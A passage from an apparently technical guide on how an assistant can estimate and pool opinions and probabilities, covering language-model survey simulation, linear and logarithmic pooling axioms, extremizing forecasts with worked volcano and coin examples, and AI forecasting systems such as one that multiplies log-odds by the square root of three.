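For each remaining group, a model writes several perspectives that its members might have. Another model, or sometimes the same one, estimates how someone with each perspective would answer. The method averages these estimates within each group and then across groups. No survey answers go into the result.

The researchers tested this with four small open models on 2,088 questions from 131 countries. The Jensen-Shannon distance from the real distributions was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages estimates from models trained on different communities' writing. In a test with one of the models, writing only one perspective per group instead of several raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31.

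Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, with a distance of 0.268 versus 0.275 for one model. The estimates tended to be worse for larger groups, so weighting by size gave the worse estimates more influence. But equal weights are hard to justify as a general rule, because a small group with unusual views would count as much as a large one.

The method also relies on token probabilities, which concentrate on one answer. Averaging over many perspectives partly offsets this, which may explain some of the improvement. The demographic detail seems to help too, since results usually got worse when the researchers removed it and kept the varied perspectives. A useful comparison would be to simply ask the model for percentages on the same questions.

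### Errors that cancel out

An estimate can closely match the opinions of a whole population and still be very wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with a hypothetical yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's estimate | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

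Swapping the two groups' figures leaves their average at 50%, so the model gets a perfect score for the population even though it has the groups backwards. A user would get the right answer about how the country divides but the wrong one about which group supports the proposal.

*Demographic Pluralism* looked for such errors by going back to individual survey responses, which covered 79% of its groups. With one model, the average Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.27 for groups and 0.21 for whole countries, so some errors probably cancelled out, although small groups' noisier survey figures also add to their distance. But estimates that were accurate for a country also tended to be accurate for the groups in it, with a correlation of 0.80, so cases as extreme as the hypothetical one were not typical.

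Hu and colleagues found that naming a specific group made estimates worse for all five models they compared. Estimates worsened most for groups defined by how religious they were, by 9.9 points out of 100, and least for men and women, by 1.2. The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the usual effect is probably smaller. Even so, an assistant that can estimate a national figure reasonably well should be more cautious about estimating how religious and secular people divide.

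### What post-training changes

Companies train a language model in two main stages. It first learns to predict text, which produces a base model, and then post-training on instructions and human ratings turns it into an assistant. In experiments published in 2024, Lake and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat version gave both sides of a question where the base model usually picked one. They thought that little of value was lost in post-training, because one answer from the chat model contained most of the useful points that the base model spread over several answers, and what it left out was mostly unhelpful.

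Later work is less reassuring. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided questions. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the researchers read token probabilities from the base models but asked the post-trained ones for percentages. Shetty and colleagues also found that models without post-training tended to match the spread of opinion on health questions better.

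Assistants' answers also vary less than people's. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) had five open models suggest uses for everyday objects, list unrelated words and write Harry Potter fan fiction. At the more random of two settings, the models gave answers similar to 50% to 55% of the human responses, depending on the task. An equally large sample from other people matched about 89%. The models fell furthest behind on unusual responses. None of these tasks involved opinions, but models may leave out uncommon views just as easily.

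*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026), a study of which climate solutions models mention, reports that earlier research most consistently attributes this loss of variety to post-training. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) both report that post-trained models can also be harder to steer towards a different perspective, and both propose changes to training. In the 2026 proposal, developers choose a rough mix of perspectives for questions that call for several, and training then improves the answers while keeping close to that mix.

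Lake and colleagues measured whether a single answer contains the useful points, and they could still be right about that. The later studies mostly measured how often each view appears, or how closely a model's figures match a population's. An assistant can explain both sides of a dispute well and still misjudge how many people take each side.

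## Averaging probabilities: linear and logarithmic pooling

An assistant can merge several experts' credences into a single pooled answer. Most methods start from one of two averages, the linear pool or the logarithmic pool. The two often agree to within a few percentage points, but when one expert is nearly certain, the probability from one pool can be more than 200 times as high as the probability from the other.

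### The two formulas

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If expert i gives a claim X the credence P_i(X) and has weight w_i, the pooled probability is

P(X) = w_1 × P_1(X) + … + w_n × P_n(X),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. With equal weights this is the ordinary mean, which is 35% for the five volcano experts.

The logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, multiplies instead of adding. It needs a list of possible answers, exactly one of which must be true. For each answer x,

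P(x) = c × P_1(x)^w_1 × … × P_n(x)^w_n,

where c is whatever number makes the results add up to one. For the volcano, the product for "eruption" is the fifth root of 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.90, or about 0.214. The product for "no eruption" is the fifth root of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.10, or about 0.509. These add up to 0.723, and 0.214 divided by 0.723 is about 30%.

For yes-or-no questions, we can skip calculating c and average the experts' log-odds to get the pooled log-odds. This works because dividing the first product by the second cancels c and leaves the geometric mean of the experts' odds. For the volcano experts, the average log-odds is −0.87, which again corresponds to 30%.

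The two pools differ because the linear pool averages percentages and the logarithmic pool averages log-odds. Experts B and E, at 10% and 90%, cancel out in both, and D, at 50%, moves neither pool away from 50%. That leaves A at 5% and C at 20%. A is 45 percentage points below 50% and C is 30 below, so A lowers the linear pool one and a half times as much as C does. In log-odds, A is at −2.94 and C at −1.39, so A lowers the logarithmic pool more than twice as much as C does, and the logarithmic pool ends up lower than the linear one.

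If A became more confident and lowered its estimate from 5% to 0.5%, the linear pool would fall only from 35% to 34%, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 30% to 21%. The median would stay at 20%, since A's estimate would still be the lowest of the five.

When all the experts are on the same side of 50%, the logarithmic pool is always at least as far from 50% as the linear pool. When experts are on both sides, this is often true, but not always. For example, credences of 27%, 27% and 88% give 50% under the logarithmic rule and 47% under the linear one.

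The weights can matter more than the formula. If the three experts who have done fieldwork on the volcano (C, D and E) count twice as much as the other two, the linear pool rises from 35% to 42% and the logarithmic pool from 30% to 39%. Both changes are larger than the original five-point gap between the pools.

### Three axioms

Theorists often compare pooling rules by stating general requirements, called axioms, and working out which rules meet them. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, discuss three axioms that distinguish linear from logarithmic pooling. Here F(P_1, …, P_n) stands for the group's pooled probabilities.

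Unanimity preservation applies when all the experts have the same credences about everything. The group should then have those credences too:

if P_1 = … = P_n = P, then F(P_1, …, P_n) = P.

Both rules satisfy this, as long as the weights add up to one.

Eventwise independence is the requirement that the group's probability for a claim A depend only on the experts' credences in A:

F(P_1, …, P_n)(A) = D_A(P_1(A), …, P_n(A)),

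where D_A is some fixed formula for that claim. The linear pool satisfies it. With three or more possible answers, the logarithmic pool doesn't (unless one expert has all the weight), because the number c depends on the credences in every answer.

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that all the experts receive. Bayes' rule is the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence, and the group should get the same result whether it applies the rule before or after pooling. If P^L means P after updating on evidence L, then

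F(P_1^L, …, P_n^L) = F(P_1, …, P_n)^L.

The logarithmic pool satisfies this when its weights add up to one, but the linear pool does so only if one expert has all the weight.

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, with at least three possible answers, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both unanimity preservation and eventwise independence. The main reason is that probabilities have to add up. If an eruption can be small or large, the group's probability of an eruption must equal its probability of a small one plus its probability of a large one. Under eventwise independence, each of these three figures depends only on the experts' credences in that particular claim. Only weighted averages guarantee that the figures add up whatever those credences are. An assistant can't give one volcanologist extra weight on large eruptions alone, because the pooled probabilities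 might no longer add up to 100%.

No equally neat theorem singles out the logarithmic pool. Dietrich and List point out that external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation also allow rules whose weights change with the experts' credences. Excluding those rules requires further technical conditions that aren't convincing in themselves.

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew conclude from the linear theorem that a rule can satisfy all three axioms only by making one expert a dictator, whose credences always become the group's.

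| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the experts' credences if they agree about everything | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps their credence in one claim if they agree about that claim | Yes | Always on yes-or-no questions, not always with more options |
| Uses only the credences in the claim itself | Yes | On yes-or-no questions only |
| Gives the same result if shared evidence arrives before or after pooling | No | Yes |

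(The table assumes that the weights add up to one and that at least two experts have some weight.)

### When new evidence arrives

Suppose one expert gives a claim a probability of 20% and another gives it 80%, and both then learn something four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by four. The first expert's odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%, and the second's go from 4:1 to 16:1, or 94%.

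| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update | 80% | 80% |
| Update first, then pool | 72% | 80% |

Suppose two experts give a claim probabilities of 20% and 80%, and new evidence multiplies the odds by four. Both pools start at 50%, and updating that pooled probability gives 80%. If the experts update first, they move to 50% and 94%. The linear pool then gives 72%, but the logarithmic pool still gives 80%, because the evidence adds the same amount to each expert's log-odds and therefore to their average.

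This could easily happen to an assistant that has a survey of experts from January and a piece of news from February. If it pools the January credences linearly and then updates on the news itself, it may get 80%, while pooling a new survey in March the same way would give 72%, even though everyone reasoned correctly. Dietrich and List add that someone could exploit the difference by choosing when to release information.

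Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that pooling before updating ought to give the same result as updating before pooling. They imagine two equally good judges of horse racing, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. When they learn that Sugar won, Daniel has the better record, so his opinion should get more weight from then on. Elkin and Pettigrew argue that external Bayesianity goes wrong by keeping the weights fixed.

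Under a theorem that Elkin and Pettigrew take from Howard Raiffa's work in the 1960s, each expert's new weight should be proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability that the expert had given to the evidence. In the example above, suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the claim was true and 20% if it was false. The first expert then gave it a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and the second gave it 68%. Weighting their updated credences accordingly gives 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 94% = 80%, the same as pooling before updating.

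So the linear pool can handle new evidence consistently only if someone tracks how well each expert predicted that evidence. An assistant that finds five percentages in a news article can't do that.

### Dividing the options and credences near zero

The logarithmic pool can give different answers to the same question depending on how the options are listed. For example, when two experts' forecasts are pooled, the probability that a volcano will stay quiet can depend on whether small and large eruptions are listed separately or as one option.

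| | Quiet | Small eruption | Large eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second expert | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Linear pool | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Logarithmic pool | 42.5% | 15% | 42.5% |

If the assistant asks only whether the volcano will stay quiet, the logarithmic pool of 80% and 10% is 40%. If it also asks how large an eruption would be, the logarithmic pool for staying quiet rises to 42.5%. The linear pool is 45% in both cases.

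The logarithmic pool also gives a small eruption a 15% chance, although both experts say 10%. Elkin and Pettigrew give a similar example, in which two people both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Logarithmic pooling over no rain, light rain and heavy rain gives about 51.5% for no rain.

Splitting an option into parts lowers its total share whenever the experts disagree about the parts' relative likelihoods, and changes nothing if they agree. In the volcano example, the first expert thinks small and large eruptions are equally likely, while the second thinks a large one is eight times as likely as a small one, so separating the two lowers the pooled chance of any eruption from 60% to 57.5%. An assistant using this rule therefore needs to fix the list of options before calculating, and keep the same list for follow-up questions.

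The two pools differ much more when one credence is near zero. If one expert says 50% and another says 0.0001%, or one in a million, the linear pool is 25%. The logarithmic pool is 0.1%, because the geometric mean of odds of 1 to 1 and about 1 to a million is 1 to 1,000. A credence of exactly zero works as a veto in the logarithmic pool, since any product that includes zero is zero.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the expert arrived at the number. Someone who has inspected the volcano and found it solid all the way down may deserve a veto. But people also write "0%" in surveys when they mean "very unlikely", and the assistant has to guess what probability they had in mind. If volcano expert A had written 0%, reading it as 1% would give a logarithmic pool of 23%, reading it as 0.1% would give 16%, and reading it as one in a million would give 5%. The linear pool would be 34% in all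 three cases. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the logarithmic pool of a yes-or-no question is undefined, because both products are zero.

### What could justify each rule

Dietrich and List distinguish two goals for a pooled probability. The procedural goal is to represent the members' opinions fairly, and the epistemic goal is to reflect the evidence or track the truth. They conclude that linear pooling can be justified procedurally but not epistemically, even when the more competent experts get more weight.

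Their procedural case rests on eventwise independence, which expresses the democratic idea that a group's view on an issue should come from its members' views on that issue. It also prevents agenda manipulation, since nobody can change the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail. They object on epistemic grounds that the linear pool may not properly use the information behind the credences.

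They recommend the logarithmic pool when the experts all have the same information but interpret it differently. If each expert has separate information, they recommend multiplicative pooling, which combines the evidence instead of averaging it. Suppose several climate experts start with a low credence in a claim, and each reaches 90% after seeing different evidence. The group's credence should be above 90%, because the experts together have more evidence than any one of them. Both the linear and the logarithmic pool would give 90%.

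On a yes-or-no question, multiplicative pooling starts from the log-odds the experts shared before they saw their separate evidence, and adds the change in each expert's log-odds since then. The result depends heavily on the starting point. If the five volcano experts all began at 50%, the multiplicative pool is 1.3%. If they all began at 20%, it is 77%, because D and E have moved up a lot, C hasn't moved, and A and B have moved down only somewhat. Published credences rarely come with a starting point. Experts in one field have also usually read many of the same papers, and this method would count those papers several times.

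Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, argue for the logarithmic pool on epistemic grounds, even when experts have separate information. They assume that everyone starts with the same probabilities, learns something true that rules out some possibilities, and then reports a full set of updated probabilities. They also assume that everyone knows what each person might have learned. Under these conditions, the logarithmic pool gives exactly the probabilities someone would hold after seeing all the evidence, while the linear pool does so only if the experts all learned the same thing.

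An example in Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* shows why. Two people consider two tosses of a coin, and both start with these probabilities, where HT means heads then tails. One then sees that the first toss was heads, and the other sees that the second was tails.

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| After seeing the first toss | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
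| After seeing the second toss | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Linear pool | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Together they know that the result was HT. The logarithmic pool gets this right because it gives zero probability to any result that either person has ruled out. The linear pool leaves a two-thirds chance on results that one of the two people knows didn't happen. Baccelli and Stewart therefore see the logarithmic pool's veto, which critics have usually treated as a defect, as a strength in cases like this one.

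Pettigrew and Weisberg have several objections to this argument. Other rules pass the same test, including one that uses harmonic means, so the test doesn't single out the logarithmic pool. If the two people started with different probabilities, the logarithmic pool merges those too, even though one person may want only the other's evidence. And anyone who reports a full set of probabilities, zeros included, has normally revealed what they saw, so it would be easier to ask them for the evidence and update on it directly. The third objection is especially relevant to an assistant, which can often read the experts' papers as well as their percentages.

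They also describe a situation in which the linear pool does well. Two people each toss the same coin many times, without sharing their results, and then say how likely the next toss is to be heads. If both made the same number of tosses, the average of their answers will be close to the share of heads in all the tosses. Suppose one gets 90 heads in 100 tosses and the other gets 50 in 100, and both began by thinking every possible bias equally likely. Their credences in heads are then about 89% and 50%. The linear pool is 70%, almost exactly what someone who had seen all 200 tosses would say, whereas the logarithmic pool is 74%.

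The linear pool is also correct when exactly one expert has the right model of the world and each expert's weight is the probability that their model is the right one. Friedman and Zeckhauser's two urns work this way, so the chance of drawing red was the linear average. Evidence changes the probability of each urn, just as Sugar's win changes how much weight Daniel should get. Both cases are counterexamples to the claim that linear pooling has no epistemic justification, though Dietrich and List could reply that they were judging a general rule with fixed weights.

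Elkin and Pettigrew defend the linear pool with arguments from scoring rules too, but they report a result against it. Suppose an assistant would adopt either of two experts' credences if it heard only that one, and would take a weighted average if it heard both. This is consistent with Bayes' rule only if, whichever expert it hears first, the assistant then expects the other's credence to be the same on average. That is possible only if the assistant is certain that the experts will agree.

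Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* identifies which pooling rules let a group follow Bayes' rule for different kinds of new information. The results assume that there is at least one possibility no expert rules out, and that the pooling rule meets some mild conditions, such as keeping all options equally likely when every expert thinks they are.

| New information | All the experts learn it | Only one expert learns it |
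|---|---|---|
| Rules out some of the options | Logarithmic, with a positive weight for at least one expert | Logarithmic, with a positive weight for every expert |
| May only make some options more or less likely | Logarithmic, with weights that add up to one | Multiplicative |

Plain averaging appears nowhere in the table, a failure that Dietrich calls "a death penalty for the averaging rule" for anyone who accepts Bayesian principles. The bottom row shows that no single formula works when some information of this kind reaches everyone and some reaches only one person. Most real panels have both shared and private information, as when volcanologists read the same literature but also have their own field notes. Dietrich's solution is for the group to have probabilities for everything it might learn, so that all new information rules something out. An assistant can't do this if it has only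 one percentage from each expert.

### A comparison on real forecasts

Another way to compare the rules is to score them on past forecasts. Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and can revise their forecasts until a question closes. Around 2021, an analyst scored several rules on the 330 most recently resolved yes-or-no questions, giving newer forecasts more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The log score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

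| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 0.090 | 0.290 |
| Median | 0.091 | 0.294 |
| Linear pool | 0.094 | 0.310 |

The logarithmic pool came first on both scores, but by small margins, and its lead over the median could easily be chance. On a larger set of 847 questions, giving newer forecasts more weight improved the linear pool's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122. Switching to the logarithmic pool without that weighting improved the score only to 0.130.

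The site's forecasters had also been too cautious in earlier years, which favours any rule that tends to move the pooled forecast away from 50%. They could see the crowd's forecast before giving their own, and a typical question had dozens of forecasters. The result is a modest reason to prefer the logarithmic pool for a large forecasting crowd like the site's around 2021. It is little guide to pooling the judgements of five volcanologists, or to questions that nobody can resolve.

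### What each rule does to disagreement

On a yes-or-no question, neither pool shows whether ten experts all said 50% or half said 5% and half said 95%. The pools differ more when each expert gives a full distribution, meaning a probability for every possible value of a quantity.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two experts forecast how far the sea will rise by 2150. One expects about 1 metre and the other about 3 metres, and each has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The linear pool has two peaks, at 1 and 3 metres, with almost nothing between them. The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 2 metres and is as narrow as each expert's own distribution. It gives a 95% chance of a rise between 1.6 and 2.4 metres, while each expert gives that range a chance of about 0.1%.

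This happens because the logarithmic pool favours values that no expert strongly rejects. The same effect occurs with discrete options. If one expert gives three options 89%, 10% and 1%, and another gives them 1%, 10% and 89%, the logarithmic pool is 33%, 35% and 33%, while the linear pool is 45%, 10% and 45%. The logarithmic pool gives the middle option the highest probability, although both experts think it unlikely.

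Sometimes the single peak is right. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who each toss a coin 100 times to estimate its bias. One gets 70 heads and the other gets 30. The linear pool of their distributions has peaks near 70% and 30%. The logarithmic pool has one peak at 50%, which matches their combined 100 heads in 200 tosses, though the distribution is too wide, as if they had seen only 100 tosses in total.

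That reasoning assumes that both people tossed the same coin in the same way. If they did, a gap of 70 against 30 would almost never occur by chance, so they more likely had different coins or one of them miscounted. The two peaks are a clue that something is wrong, and the logarithmic pool removes that clue. Experts who forecast 1 metre and 3 metres of sea-level rise may likewise disagree about whether an ice sheet will collapse. In that case, 2 metres is a value that neither theory predicts, rather than a compromise between two noisy measurements.

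Kárný (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities*, proposes a hybrid of linear and logarithmic pooling for distributions that overlap only slightly, and gives echo chambers as a real-life example. The hybrid method divides the range of values into regions, pools logarithmically within each region, and then combines the regions linearly. In the paper's worked example, two distributions overlap only in the middle of the range. The logarithmic pool gives the outer parts no probability because one of the distributions is zero in each. The hybrid gives 11% to one side, 21% to the other, and 68% to the middle.

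Even the linear pool preserves the disagreement only if the assistant reports the whole distribution. For sea-level rise, the linear and logarithmic pools both have a mean of 2 metres, so an assistant that reports only "about 2 metres" hides both peaks whichever rule it used.

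## Extremizing a pooled forecast

When several people each have part of the evidence, the average of their probabilities is often not extreme enough. Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which usually means moving the pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%. This can make the forecast more accurate, but it can also produce a number that nobody in the group believes.

### Two flips of one coin

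Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from always tails to always heads is equally likely. Two people each see a different flip, and both flips land heads. Each then estimates the chance that the next flip will land heads. By a standard result in probability, someone who has seen h heads in n flips should answer (h + 1)/(n + 2). Each of them has seen one head in one flip, so each says 2/3. Someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4.

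The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median all give 2/3, since that is what both people said. None of them allows for the fact that there were two flips. In log-odds, 2/3 is ln 2, or 0.69, and 3/4 is ln 3, or 1.10. To get the right answer, we would have to multiply the average log-odds by

ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.58.

But if the two people saw the same flip, there is only one piece of evidence, and 2/3 is correct. Their reports are the same in either case, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

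Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. One coin is drawn at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once and estimate the chance that it is the two-headed one. Each arrives at 2/3. If they saw different flips, the combined answer is 4/5, because each head doubles the odds, and two heads raise them from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1.

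Two reports of 2/3 can therefore call for quite different factors:

| What the two people saw | Combined answer | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| The same flip | 67% | 1 |
| Ten flips each, with seven heads each, of a coin of unknown bias | 68% | 1.10 |
| One flip each of a coin of unknown bias | 75% | 1.58 |
| One flip each of a coin that is either fair or two-headed | 80% | 2 |

With ten flips each, both people already have reasonable evidence that the coin favours heads, and another ten similar flips change little. This is why plain averaging worked so well in the previous section for two people with 100 flips each.

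### The formula

If n people give the probabilities p_1 to p_n, the extremized pool p̂ is

log-odds(p̂) = d × (1/n) × [log-odds(p_1) + … + log-odds(p_n)],

where d is the extremizing factor. A factor of 1 gives the logarithmic pool, and a factor of n gives the multiplicative pool for experts who all started at 50%.

The five volcano experts' average log-odds is −0.87, a probability of about 30%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 gives −1.30, or 21%, and multiplying it by 2 gives 15%.

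If all five experts say 70%, their odds are 7 to 3. Extremizing by a factor of 2 squares those odds to 49 to 9, or about 84%, which none of the experts believes. It could still be a better forecast than 70% if the experts reached their figures from different evidence. If they all read the same report and interpreted it correctly, 70% is right. Over 100 such questions, someone who relied on the 84% would expect to be wrong 16 times but would be wrong about 30 times.

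Extremizing therefore violates unanimity preservation. It also exaggerates the effect of news that everyone has heard. In the previous section's example, two experts started at 20% and 80%, and new evidence multiplied each expert's odds by four. With an extremizing factor of 1.5, pooling before the update still gives 80%, but pooling after it gives 89%, because extremizing turns average odds of 4 to 1 into 8 to 1. An assistant would do better to extremize the forecasts made before the news and then account for the news once.

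### Evidence from human forecasters

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) say that averaged forecasts are too cautious partly because of random error near the ends of the scale. Someone who should say 95% can be too high by only 5 points but too low by much more. Suppose three people should all say 95% but actually say 81%, 95% and 98.8%. The two errors are about the same size in log-odds, yet the mean falls to 92%. The median and the average of the log-odds both stay at 95%, so this is mainly a problem for the linear pool.

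Their other explanation is missing information, as in the coin example. People sensibly make less extreme forecasts because they know they haven't seen everything, but the group has seen more than any one member. This affects the mean, the median and the average log-odds alike.

Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of different forecasts is unreliable even if each forecaster is perfectly reliable, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The coin of unknown bias shows how. When either person says 2/3, the next flip lands heads two times in three. But the two forecasts average 2/3 only when both people have seen heads, and then the next flip lands heads three times in four.

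In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested extremizing on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Multiplying the average log-odds by a single factor beat several widely used ways of combining the forecasts. The factor that gave the best Brier score lay between 1.161 and 3.921. For the volcano panel, the low end of that range gives 27% and the high end gives 3%. The study therefore provided good evidence for some extremizing, but the best amount remained very uncertain because there were only 69 outcomes.

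### A guarantee and its assumptions

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for an extremizing factor that would work reasonably well even in the worst case, rather than fitting one to past forecasts. In their setting, experts estimate a quantity, and someone has to combine the estimates without knowing how the experts' evidence overlaps. This person does know the prior, the estimate that everyone would have given before seeing any evidence.

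They measure performance by how much the combined estimate improves on the prior in squared error, as a share of the improvement possible for someone with all the evidence. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the estimate is as good as possible. These are the lowest scores each method can get under their assumptions:

| Number of experts | Pick one expert at random | Average | Extremized average |
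|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 |

Neyman and Roughgarden's method moves the average forecast away from the prior. In one of their examples, economic growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average forecast is 1.3%, 1.7 points below the prior. Multiplying that gap by 1.5, a factor chosen here for illustration, would put the combined forecast 2.5 points below the prior, at 0.5%. The factor they recommend depends on the number of experts and approaches √3, about 1.73, as that number grows.

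The guarantee depends on a condition called projective substitutes. Roughly, each extra expert's evidence must be worth less when more of the other evidence is already available. Some evidence is instead worth more in combination. Suppose two people each see one of two independent random digits, either 0 or 1, and the question is whether the digits match. Each person alone can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. No method of pooling their two 50% forecasts can recover it.

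Applying √3 to probabilities can also give impossible results. If the prior is 50% and the average forecast is 90%, moving the average 1.73 times as far from the prior gives 119%. Multiplying log-odds avoids this, but the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to that calculation. Neyman and Roughgarden also show that any fixed factor is a compromise, because the best amount of extremizing ranges from none when the experts' signals are identical to a lot when they are independent.

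### Extremizing from a base rate

Moving a forecast towards the nearer of 0% and 100% makes sense only if 50% was a sensible starting point. Satopää and Ungar imagine a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have seen something that makes rain more likely than usual, so if they have different evidence, the combined forecast should be above 30%, but extremizing away from 50% would move it below 30%.

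If b is the log-odds of the base rate, the formula becomes

log-odds(p̂) = b + d × (average log-odds − b).

With a factor of 1.5 and a base rate of 20%, the 30% forecast rises to 36%. The earlier formula, in which b is zero, would lower the same forecast to 22%.

The mistake can be much larger for rare events. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for someone who has it. After a positive result, the chance of disease is about 1%. Suppose two doctors each see a different positive test for the same patient, and the tests make their errors independently. Both doctors say 1%, but the two positive tests together raise the chance to about 9%. Extremizing from the base rate with a factor of 2 gives this answer. Extremizing from 50% with the same factor gives 0.01%, which is below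 the base rate even though both tests were positive.

The volcano panel's pooled answer depends just as heavily on where the experts started:

| Base rate | Factor 1 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 21% | 15% |
| 20% | 30% | 35% | 41% |
| 5% | 30% | 54% | 77% |

If volcanoes like this one erupt in only 5% of ten-year periods, a panel average of 30% is alarming, and even more so if the experts relied on separate evidence. But an assistant has to choose which volcanoes count as similar. It could use this volcano's own history, all volcanoes in the region, or all volcanoes with the same type of magma, and each may have a different base rate. This decision can affect the answer more than the choice between a linear and a logarithmic pool.

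An analysis of 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus suggests that extremizing from the base rate works better in practice than extremizing from 50%. A logarithmic pool that gave more weight to newer forecasts had a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing from 50% lowered the score to 0.111, and extremizing from 36%, roughly the share of questions that resolved as yes, lowered it to 0.106. The last score is somewhat optimistic because the 36% came from the same questions, so nobody could have known it exactly in advance.

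### When extremizing makes a forecast worse

Shared evidence is the most obvious danger, as with volcanologists who have read the same papers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites a standard formula for how much this matters. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, then n forecasters are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 1.7 independent experts, and even a thousand are worth just under two. Counting the names on a panel therefore says little about how much to extremize.

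The experts may also have been overconfident to begin with. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) works out the right factor for two sources that have separate evidence and both exaggerate, so that their log-odds are k times as large as they should be. The factor is 2/k. If they don't exaggerate, it is 2. If they double their log-odds, it is 1, so the ordinary logarithmic pool is correct. If they triple them, it is 2/3, and the pooled forecast should move towards 50%.

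Comparing past forecasts with outcomes can reveal overconfidence, but a group's calibration can change. By one critic's measure, Metaculus forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident in the following period. An extremizing factor that corrected the early forecasts would have been too large for the later ones. Metaculus also shows forecasters the crowd's forecast, so some of them may already have allowed for what others know.

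Some factor will improve the score of any set of past forecasts that needs correction. That improvement alone does not show that the same factor will help with the next set. The fairer test is to choose the factor using one group of questions and score it on another, as researchers have recently done with AI forecasters.

### AI systems that pool many forecasts

A language model's forecasts vary from run to run, partly because each run may search for different things. AI forecasting systems therefore often run a model several times and combine the results. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research a question separately. A supervising agent then looks for points where they disagree and searches for evidence that could settle them. Finally, the system multiplies the log-odds of the resulting forecast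 by √3.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark drawn from prediction markets and public datasets, a single run had an average Brier score of 0.1182. Averaging ten runs improved this to 0.1140, and extremizing with √3 improved it to 0.1076. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.1110 on the same questions. The difference between their score and the system's was not statistically significant.

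Alur and colleagues extremize mainly because language models hedge, not for the reason in the coin example. They asked OpenAI's o3 model whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. The model's reasoning put the chance of the record surviving any given week above 99%. It then listed some unlikely ways he could lose the record and lowered its answer from 98% to 97% as a hedge. Running the same model ten times doesn't remove this habit, because every run may have it.

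They also tested correction parameters fitted to data. Fitting them to ForecastBench, leaving out the question being scored, gave a Brier score of 0.1071, slightly better than √3. Fitting them to a different benchmark gave 0.1104, which lost more than 40% of the gain from √3. The best factor, chosen after the outcomes were known, was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI system.

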